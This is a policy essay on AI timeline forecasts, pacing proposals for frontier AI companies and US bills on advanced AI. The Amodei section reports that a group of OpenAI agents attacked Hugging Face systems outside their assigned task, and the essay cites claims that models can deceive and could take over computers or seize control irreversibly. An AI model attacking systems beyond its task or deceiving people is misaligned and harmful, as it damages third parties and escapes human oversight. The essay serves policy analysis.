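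AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that the rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but OpenAI raised that one too. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give much useful help to people with only basic training. The fourth forecast, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. If a government tied its rules to a company's own ratings, the company could likewise drop a category that the rules depended on.

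The most useful result for lawmakers is that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Respondents with earlier dates predicted higher scores, and their forecasts were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance.

People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, whose work on explosive growth came up earlier, expects AGI to take decades, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives them more weight and expects AGI much sooner. A correct forecast of a benchmark score is not evidence for either view over the other.

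The comparison covers a single year and a narrow range of opinion. Since 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, most of those with "long" timelines expected it in the 2030s. The survey therefore shows very little about how well someone with the median LEAP expert's date of 2050 would have done.

### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts, grades them and explains its revisions, so its record is unusually easy to follow. In April 2025 its members published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about three years. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely for AGI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

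The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

Newspapers missed this distinction when the group published later dates that winter. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for example, reported that autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that such articles compared the year the group had earlier considered most likely with its new median. The table shows which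 milestone each date refers to and, except in its last row, compares medians for Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
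| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. An automated coder, which is a lower bar, is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) comes between the two, because it must also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers. In the table, Lifland's forecast of 2035 and his forecast of 2027 ten months later refer to different milestones, so the gap between them doesn't show how much his views changed.

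The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would help less with AI research before that point. The group says its changes to the model affected the forecast more than any new evidence about AI did.

New evidence explains more of the next revision. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought that the length of software tasks AI could handle was doubling every five and a half months. New models led Kokotajlo to cut this estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. After trying Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered that to one year.

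By August the estimates had moved earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave ranges as well as medians. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland also thought one could arrive soon, but his forecast did not reach 90% until October 2070. The group decided that its dates would from then on assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Its members had not always assumed this before, so the older dates are not strictly comparable with the newer ones.

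Less than three months later, METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

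The size of the model's error depends on METR's disputed estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the true share is below half, as Karthik Tadepalli argues, AI sped things up less and the error was smaller. Events given a 4% chance should also happen one time in 25, so a single one doesn't prove the model was bad. But this model expected the fastest progress of any in the group, so the others presumably gave the event an even lower chance.

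To get new dates, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median future, a SAR arrives in February 2027. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because it relies on outcomes that were very unlikely under the model, and the group could not establish why the model was wrong. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. That agreement is only partly reassuring, because several of the methods depend on data from the same company.

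The blogger thezvi accepts much of the same evidence but is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also argues that many of the November revisions corrected a failure to take earlier evidence seriously. Readers can check this against the forecasters' past revisions. A forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it immediately, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they have been learning too slowly.

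Lifland moved his median for AGI earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. He made one of those changes after finding in 2022 that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020, then stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 for five years. His dates have held up better so far, in the sense that other forecasters have moved towards them. But AGI by the group's definition has not arrived, so nobody can yet say that he was right.

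### Jobs, money and public opinion

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a more confusing record. AI Digest's respondents expected the three companies' annualized revenue (their current income scaled up to a full year) to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached almost twice that. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains only part of the error. Some respondents expected revenue to triple, which would have given about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold.

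Other forecasters overestimated what would happen. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that revenue grew more slowly than the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He also expected secret methods to give American companies a lasting lead, but the post puts the best Chinese models only three to six months behind. AI Digest's respondents expected far more public concern about technology than there was.

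The results were also mixed when the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, found that measurable progress had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace. A critic noted in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, while the estimated boost that AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what the group had predicted. Company revenue was at 80%, and a member of the group replied that it had since overtaken the prediction.

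By August the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90%, but it still said its largest quantitative error was in forecasting public attention to AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also acknowledges that China had apparently not merged its AI companies' work into a national effort, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026. Predicting what governments and voters will do about AI seems to need different knowledge from predicting what AI can do.

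Almost none of the forecasts about jobs and economic growth can be checked yet. LEAP's median expert expects about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies to have a year's experience or less from 2026 to 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Superforecasters expect the share to recover to 10% by 2040. The first of these forecasts covers 2026, which isn't over, and one year's hiring could reflect interest rates as much as AI. The growth forecasts in the Chicago study cover periods that end in 2029 or later.

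These forecasts will be harder to score than a programming test, even once they come due. The median LEAP expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The institute showed respondents a starting figure of 2%, but the economists who had produced it later revised their estimate to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of about 4%. The forecast of 18% is nine times the original figure but only about four and a half times the revised midpoint. If researchers can't measure the present level more precisely than that, they may never agree on how good the forecasts were.

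Some evidence also suggests that AI has exceeded expectations mainly on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster's account, compares software tasks by how long they take people. The forecaster had expected AI to handle easily checked tasks about four times as long as METR's usual tests suggest, but it can handle tasks about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, AI manages only a half or a third of the length that METR's tests suggest. Most occupations look more like these randomly chosen tasks. After the Riemann proof, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* similarly argued that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

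### Why short-term success doesn't settle the long-term question

Very few long-range forecasts of AGI have reached their predicted dates. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrongly predicted it for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks that such forecasts, which compare computing power with the human brain, have a surprisingly good record. But it judges the old dates against what well-informed people expect today, so if those expectations are wrong, the old forecasts are too.

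Lawmakers might hope to use short-term predictions as a substitute, but these help only when the rival theories predict different things. Suppose a lawmaker thinks it equally likely that AGI is five years away or forty. A benchmark score then rises sharply. If the first theory gave that an 80% chance and the second gave it 70%, the lawmaker's confidence in the first should rise only to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%

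Suppose that companies begin to hand whole projects to AI without supervision, and that the first theory gave this a 60% chance and the second only 15%. The same calculation now gives the first theory a probability of 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.15) = 80%. One observation on which the theories differ this much is stronger evidence than several on which they nearly agree. Most of the forecasts that researchers have scored so far are about benchmarks, on which people with short and long timelines can agree.

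A simple count of successes is even less informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A success rate of 48% could be excellent or poor depending on how bold the predictions were, and readers cannot judge that without a probability for each one.

When a rule depends on what AI will be able to do on tasks that a computer can check, such as finding weaknesses in software, lawmakers should assume, based on the record, that the median expert's date is more likely to be too late than too early. They have no good reason to make the same correction to forecasts of unemployment, wages or tax revenue. To compare two witnesses, they could ask each for the probabilities of events in the next year or two that their theories predict differently, and invite them back once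 the outcomes are known.

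## The case for preparing for the fastest plausible path

Some people who work on AI policy want governments to start building institutions for the fastest plausible path now, even if a slower one seems more likely. They argue that if AI advances rapidly and governments are unprepared, the damage may be permanent, whereas if governments prepare and AI advances slowly, they lose mostly money and time. Because laws take years to pass, they also doubt that lawmakers could still act effectively after waiting two years to see which experts' predictions came true.

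Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Congress shows how slow lawmaking can be. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they split it into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to eight committees. By 17 September, nine days after OpenAI published its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, none of the bills had reached the House floor.

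### When acting early pays

Suppose a government is deciding whether to set up an agency that can test AI models and stop dangerous ones. If progress turns out slow, the agency wastes an amount C. If progress is rapid, the agency saves an amount S, after subtracting its own cost. If the chance of rapid progress is p, acting early gains on average

p × S − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when

p > C / (C + S)

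If C is €30 billion and S is €80 billion, the government should act once the chance of rapid progress exceeds 30 ÷ 110, or 27%. Published forecasts fall on both sides of that threshold. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, and Metaculus users gave it 50% by 2033, while someone with the median LEAP expert's views gives it 20% by 2039. These forecasts use different definitions and dates, so they are only rough substitutes for p, but a lawmaker would act if they trusted the first and wait if they trusted the last.

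If S is €1,000 billion, the threshold falls to 30 ÷ 1,030, or 2.9%. All of those forecasts are above it, so most of the disagreement about dates no longer matters. Some still does, because a quarter of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey saw less than a 1% chance that machines could do every job by 2048.

S is the amount the policy saves, which can be much smaller than the disaster it is meant to prevent. Suppose the agency would save €1,000 billion if it worked, but has only a one-in-ten chance of working and otherwise wastes its €30 billion. The chance that progress is rapid *and* the agency works must exceed 2.9%, so the chance of rapid progress must exceed 29%, slightly more than when the agency reliably saved €80 billion. A measure that probably won't help can therefore be unjustified even when the potential loss is huge.

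The rule also assumes that the government must choose now. If it could wait a year, learn more and still act in time, waiting would often be better. The case for early action therefore depends as much on how long governments take to act as on how fast AI develops.

### How much rapid progress adds to the danger

LEAP's survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026 gives some idea of how large S might be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

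| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A tenth of today's population is about 820 million people. The four-point difference in 2050 therefore amounts to about 33 million deaths on average, even if every such catastrophe killed only the minimum number. A policy that removed a tenth of this extra risk would save about 3.3 million lives on average. Nobody knows whether any available policy could do that, and the survey didn't include a question about it.

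Experts see a 1% risk by 2050 even if progress is slow, so an agency built for rapid progress would still be of some use in a slow world. This makes C smaller than it first appears.

If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the risk at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, so most of it comes after 2030. A law begun now could be in force by 2030, even if it took as long as the AI Act. The forecasts therefore support starting to legislate now more strongly than they support an emergency halt, unless companies make the decisive mistakes years before anyone dies from them.

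Smaller disasters seem much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public said 35%. If such an event happens, both expert groups put the chance that it comes by 2035 at 50%. Some forecasters expected warning events like these to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Others thought a catastrophe on that scale was more likely. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

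### Proposals to slow the leading companies

Some people who expect rapid progress want to prepare for it and also to limit how fast the abilities of the most advanced models grow, which they call pacing. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case they are ever needed. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

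The following week, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to do it. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group treats a pause as a stopgap because employees could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data for later.

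A longer-lasting rule would reserve perhaps 70% of each company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so the group would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that disguised other work as safety research would then be paying for results its competitors could use. But the requirement might also lead companies to keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start the safety research share at about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

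Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only after some delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This rule is a small burden if progress is slow. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a nine-month-old model has about 59% of the newest model's ability. If the measure doubles every three months, the older model has only an eighth. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself could accept such a rule, because they would expect it to change little. In the break-even formula, C is small for this rule, but S could still be large.

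The group prefers a cap on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. In the group's illustration, AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly, and the cap reduces it to about 40%. Three companies each at 1% a month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. If the dangerous period lasted 30 months, the same cap would allow a risk of about 60%, so a longer slowdown would need a lower cap. The group acknowledges that even 1% is enormous by ordinary standards; US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

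The cap is also the hardest of the four to apply fairly. Airlines have decades of accident records, but METR's existing risk report on AI companies gives no numerical estimates of risk. In the 2024 study, the median estimate of existential risk was 20% among worried experts and 0.12% among skeptics. A government could make almost any company pass or fail by choosing assessors from one group or the other.

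The AI Futures Project's members agree that aggressive pacing should begin when AI can fully automate coding. In August, they disagreed about whether to begin it immediately, with some clearly in favor and others neutral or only weakly in favor. But all supported trying moderate limits right away. The break-even rule explains this pattern well. A small trial has few downsides, so people with different timelines can support it, while a severe slowdown has much larger downsides and requires more confidence that AI is moving fast.

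### Amodei's change of mind

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task. The attack, on the AI company Hugging Face, did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar behavior could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

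He also said a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023 because models could not yet deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right about 2023, acting on the fastest plausible path can waste time as well as money, because researchers may not know how to use a pause that comes too early.

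Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. On 30 November, Amodei added an outline for legislation that included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That wait is at most a third of the delay the AI Futures Project suggested. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would wait longer if he was not satisfied with its safety and security by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

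### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
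|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations |
| Main control | Government approval before each release | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release | No binding federal safety standards |
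| Power to limit how fast abilities grow | No | Yes | No |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Its licensing system resembles the one Sexton (2026) proposes in *Check Before Launch*. Sexton notes that the United States already regulates many products before they reach the public. Medicines are one example, but an unreleased drug doesn't help its maker develop the next one. Months before releasing a model, an AI company can use it to develop its successor, so approval at release may come too late.

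The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government's AI testing center require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties.

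Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if it were enacted in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. In August the AI Futures Project's members gave median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that can fully automate coding, and the group has since moved its forecasts earlier. In the group's illustration, AI takes a year and a half at full speed to get from automating all coding to beating top experts at nearly everything. If the Act became law at the start of that period, most of its measures would not apply until the end. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt dangerous models would start almost immediately, so in a rapid scenario the government might have to rely on emergency orders before it had the inspectors and standards to use them well.

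The FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three, but it covers more than remote dangers. The July version, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. LEAP's experts consider an event of roughly that size more likely than not by 2050.

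Legislators can easily write a bill that misses the danger they have in mind. The narrower AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down AI systems after serious incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

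The bills' prospects are uncertain. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and some Republicans may support the bills, but President Donald Trump has resisted rules that could hold back the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In September he and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures, including safety audits. His administration has since told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

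### The benefits of not waiting

People who oppose a slowdown argue that it would lead to deaths as well as lost profits. LEAP's experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.15 million fewer people in 2050 after rapid progress than after slow progress. If a one-year delay caused that many deaths, it would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing 820 million people by about 0.14 percentage points to prevent as many deaths, on average, as it caused. The median expert thinks rapid progress adds four percentage points to that risk by 2050, so even a modestly effective delay could be worthwhile.

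The calculation changes for someone who expects more from AI. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI could prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would result in 30 million deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to remove nearly all of the four-point difference. Those who expect the most from AI therefore have the strongest reason to object to delay, unless they also expect a catastrophe to be far worse than LEAP's minimum, as many of them do.

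Supporters of pacing can reply that delaying new models by a year would not delay every cure by a year. New drugs would still need clinical trials, and under the AI Futures Project's main proposal, medical researchers could keep using existing models, with more computing power available to run them. This reply works for a temporary slowdown but not for the permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance, so the ban could permanently rule out many of the benefits. C would then be a permanent loss, contrary to what the argument for early action assumes.

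### Who would control the pace

Any institution strong enough to slow AI would also have great power over the companies that build it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to giving the industry that power and notes that Anthropic is winning the race its CEO, Amodei, wants to slow. When Amodei argued in June that governments should be able to block dangerous models, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

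Anthropic's lobbying later gave critics a different reason for distrust. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that a draft bill the company had circulated in October was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A company that publicly supports a slowdown while privately seeking weak rules should not decide how either works.

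Giving a government the power to block AI models has its own risks. The median expert in the LEAP survey gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. A government that was becoming authoritarian could use this power to punish companies it disliked or to reserve the best AI for itself.

The AI Futures Project's proposals differ considerably in how easily officials could abuse them. A rule requiring companies to give 70% of their computing power to customers applies equally to all of them, and auditors can check it. A cap on risk depends on the assessors' judgment, and a company that failed the assessment would struggle to prove bias. The group prefers the cap if a competent and honest government runs it. Lawmakers who don't know who will govern in 2030 have good reason to prefer the cruder 70% rule.

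But officials would still have this power if the law stayed unchanged. The US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June without any of these bills, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A statute could at least state when officials may intervene and let companies challenge those interventions. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and limits the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

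### Rivals who do not slow down

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the United States could lose its lead without making the world much safer. In August the AI Futures Project put that lead at four to eight months. It estimated that China would take longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers rely partly on American methods and on the output of American models for training. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow China somewhat too.

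American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to build a superhuman system, China might steal it soon afterwards. The group thinks that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead of China when such systems arrive.

These arguments support a slowdown of limited length. The group says a slowdown by the United States alone could gain at most a year or so, which is the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. A longer slowdown would require China to cooperate or regulate its own companies. The group's earlier plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040 and depends on an international agreement.

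Neither government has shown much enthusiasm. Trump rejected Amodei's call, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's support for tighter controls on chip exports to China makes that suspicion understandable. The two countries have made a small start, though. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress, a policy organization, recommends using the existing talks to prepare ways of checking compliance before either side agrees to limits. This would take little effort, and without it a later agreement could take years to enforce.

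### Very small chances of enormous losses

Under the break-even rule, the chance needed to justify action shrinks towards zero as S grows. If C is €30 billion and S is €1 million billion, the government should act on any chance above about one in 33,000. Someone who wanted a particular law could always use the rule to justify it by describing a large enough disaster.

The same method can justify the opposite policy. There may be a tiny chance that a powerful AI regulator would help create a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. If that loss is also enormous, the method favors having no regulator. Lawmakers would then have to compare two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

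Supporters of early action reply that the probabilities behind their case aren't tiny. The median expert's 5% is one chance in 20, and people insure their homes against much less likely events. Even the skeptics' 0.12% in the 2024 study is about one in 830. But the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 survey on human extinction showed that answers about disasters this unlikely can change enormously depending on how the question is asked. Lawmakers can take LEAP's forecasts as evidence that experts think rapid progress is more dangerous than slow progress, but should not put much weight on the exact percentages.

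One safeguard is to require evidence that a measure would work, since even a vast S must be multiplied by the chance of achieving it. Another is to check whether the measure would be worthwhile without a catastrophe. LEAP's experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and works only against the attacks that rapid progress makes possible, preventing a tenth of the extra $24 billion in losses. It would save $2.4 billion if progress were rapid and nothing otherwise, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of rapid progress exceeded 1 ÷ 2.4, or about 42%. Whether to adopt it would therefore depend on the disputed timelines.

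## The case for strengthening society and regulating known harms

The break-even rule needs a probability of AI catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal" technology, think nobody has one that a government should act on. They would rather governments fund defenses that help however AI develops, and regulate AI where people use it and its harms are visible. They reject most limits on who may build or hold powerful models. People who expect slow progress can easily accept this position, but some who take rapid progress seriously also agree with parts of it.

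### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, an official who uses a forecast to restrict what people may do owes them an explanation, and can give one only if the forecaster has explained the forecast. Their example is a restriction on open models, whose files anyone can download and run. The people and companies who benefit from such models would lose out and would want to know why.

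A forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by counting similar past cases, reasoning from a reliable theory or relying on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for forecasts of human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past cases among similar drivers. The estimate might vary by a fifth depending on which drivers they treat as similar, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political forecasters use looser comparisons. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but someone forecasting a Greek exit could look at how often countries had withdrawn from other international agreements. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps a forecaster judge the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent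 AI and whether they would lose control of it.

Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often very large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but this requires shaky assumptions about the brain and doesn't address loss of control.

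The remaining basis for estimating the risk is judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero. These gaps remained after months of debate. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, for example that AI could persuade operators to hand over vital systems, or that it could seek resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

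The argument would remove one set of forecasts from the case for pacing, including the LEAP panel's estimate of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 after rapid progress, but would leave most of the others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept governments using forecasts of benchmark scores or economic effects, because people can check them and because preparing for unemployment restricts hardly anyone.

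One reader of the essay objected that its doubts about estimating existential risk also apply to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know. They answer such complaints in a footnote, saying that people who want the state to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. But this treats leaving companies alone as the neutral choice. Someone who thinks an AI company is endangering the public could reply that the company is also acting on a controversial belief, that its model is safe, and that other people would be harmed if it were wrong. The burden-of-proof principle is a reasonable view of what governments owe their citizens, but it can't settle whether it would be worse to restrict AI by mistake or to leave it unrestricted by mistake.

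### Scoring people who forecast rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record of forecasting elections or wars is a reason to trust someone's forecasts about AI. They argue that the skill may not carry over, and that ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate small risks.

Suppose forecasters F and G both know the true chance of every event. F always reports it, but G never gives a figure below 1%. When an event's true chance p is below 1%, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (0.01 − p)², which averages about 0.00003 over such events. If true chances range evenly from 0 to 100%, only one event in 100 is this unlikely, so G's overall disadvantage is about 0.0000003. Luck makes the score on a single event vary by about a million times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each person would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for us to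 be 95% sure that F would score better.

The figure of a trillion questions is so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 800 would be enough. Researchers could then detect a forecaster who habitually exaggerates to this degree, though this would get harder as the risks got smaller. The test would still use forecasts of events like floods and coups, so it would remain doubtful whether the skill carries over to AI.

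Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring method also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts a 0% chance on something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range. The evidence for this bias is mixed, since correcting for the overrepresentation of people with ties to effective altruism hardly changed LEAP's main results.

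Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments use superforecasters' estimates than AI experts', if they must use any. That advice looks weaker than it did in 2024. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

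### Defenses that don't depend on the source of the harm

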